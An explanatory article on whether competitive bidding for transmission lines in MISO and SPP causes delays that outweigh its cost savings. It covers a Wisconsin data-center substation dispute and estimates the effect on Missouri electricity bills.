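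When Schleis asked Katie Jereza of the Department of Energy about competitive bidding, she said it had made lines faster and cheaper in some parts of the country, but "in other areas it hasn't worked as well." Her answer fits the evidence better than either side's average. S&P Global reported in December 2025 that Order 1000 had not led to a construction boom or to major improvements in speed or cost.

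### Does bidding slow down urgent lines?

The utilities' stronger argument is that bidding takes time. MISO's rules allow 60 days to invite bids, 165 days for developers to prepare them, 165 days to choose a winner and 60 days to sign an agreement, or about 15 months in total. SPP's basic schedule takes about ten months. Both operators sometimes stagger their contests, which takes longer.

The coalition calculates that bidding has averaged 20 months in MISO and more than 16 in SPP. MISO puts its own range at 8 to 20 months. The utilities add that when they know a line will be theirs, they can start on engineering and permits before the operator's board approves it. Davis Strobridge of ITC, one of the nine companies, told Schleis that the country could risk experimenting in 2011 because demand was growing slowly, but can't now.

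MISO agrees that bidding takes time but doubts that it delays the lines' opening. It sets each line's opening date before deciding whether to take bids, and its progress reports show no difference in timing between bid lines and other lines. These reports are weak evidence so far, because most of the lines are years from completion and delays often appear during permitting or construction.

The two sides also disagree about whether bidding delayed grid work for a data center in Wisconsin. In January 2026, MISO awarded a group of projects there to the developer Viridon. The group included three substations that the data center needed by December 2027, more than five years earlier than first planned. MISO doubted that Viridon could get state approval in time, so it gave the substations to the incumbent, ATC. The utilities say bidding held up the work, but MISO says it caused no delay because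 the 2027 date became final only after developers had submitted their bids. MISO has the stronger argument, but the case shows that an outside developer may need state approvals that an incumbent already has.

Whether the lower price from bidding is worth the delay depends on how much later the line opens as a result. If bidding cut the cost of a $1 billion line by 20%, it would save $200 million. The coalition estimates that each year of delay costs $150 million to $370 million in lost benefits, such as cheaper power. At those rates, opening 6 to 16 months late would cancel the saving. If a year's delay also raised construction costs by 20%, as the coalition says, opening four to seven months late would cancel it.

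Michael Schnitzer, an expert witness for the utilities, concluded that the losses from delay would be 2 to 11 times as large as a 20% saving. But he assumed that bidding delays service, which MISO disputes. He also counted $394 million to $749 million a year in losses for every 1,000 MW of data centers that have to wait for power. Much of that would presumably fall on technology companies and their users, so his estimate is a poor guide to the effect on household bills.

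The Harvard Electricity Law Initiative argued that if bidding is too slow, FERC should speed it up rather than abolish it. MISO has already begun speeding it up. Its rules allow 165 days to evaluate bids, but it took 90 days for one small line and less than 130 for two 765-kilovolt projects worth a combined $1.7 billion. The utilities reply that saving a few months isn't enough and that rushed bidding would be less rigorous. Faster bidding seems worth trying before a five-year suspension, especially for lines that won't open until the 2030s.

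### What it could mean for Missouri bills

As a rough estimate, if bidding covered a third of MISO's 2024 portfolio and cut the cost of those lines by 20%, Missouri's zone would save about $147 million of its $2.2 billion share over 20 years, or $7 million a year. Spread evenly over Ameren's 1.26 million Missouri customers, that is less than $6 a year each.

The saving would be larger if MISO and SPP took bids on more kinds of lines, but opponents of the utilities' request are mainly trying to keep the limited bidding that already exists. Bidding on transmission lines also wouldn't lower the cost of new power plants, which is the larger expense for Missouri.
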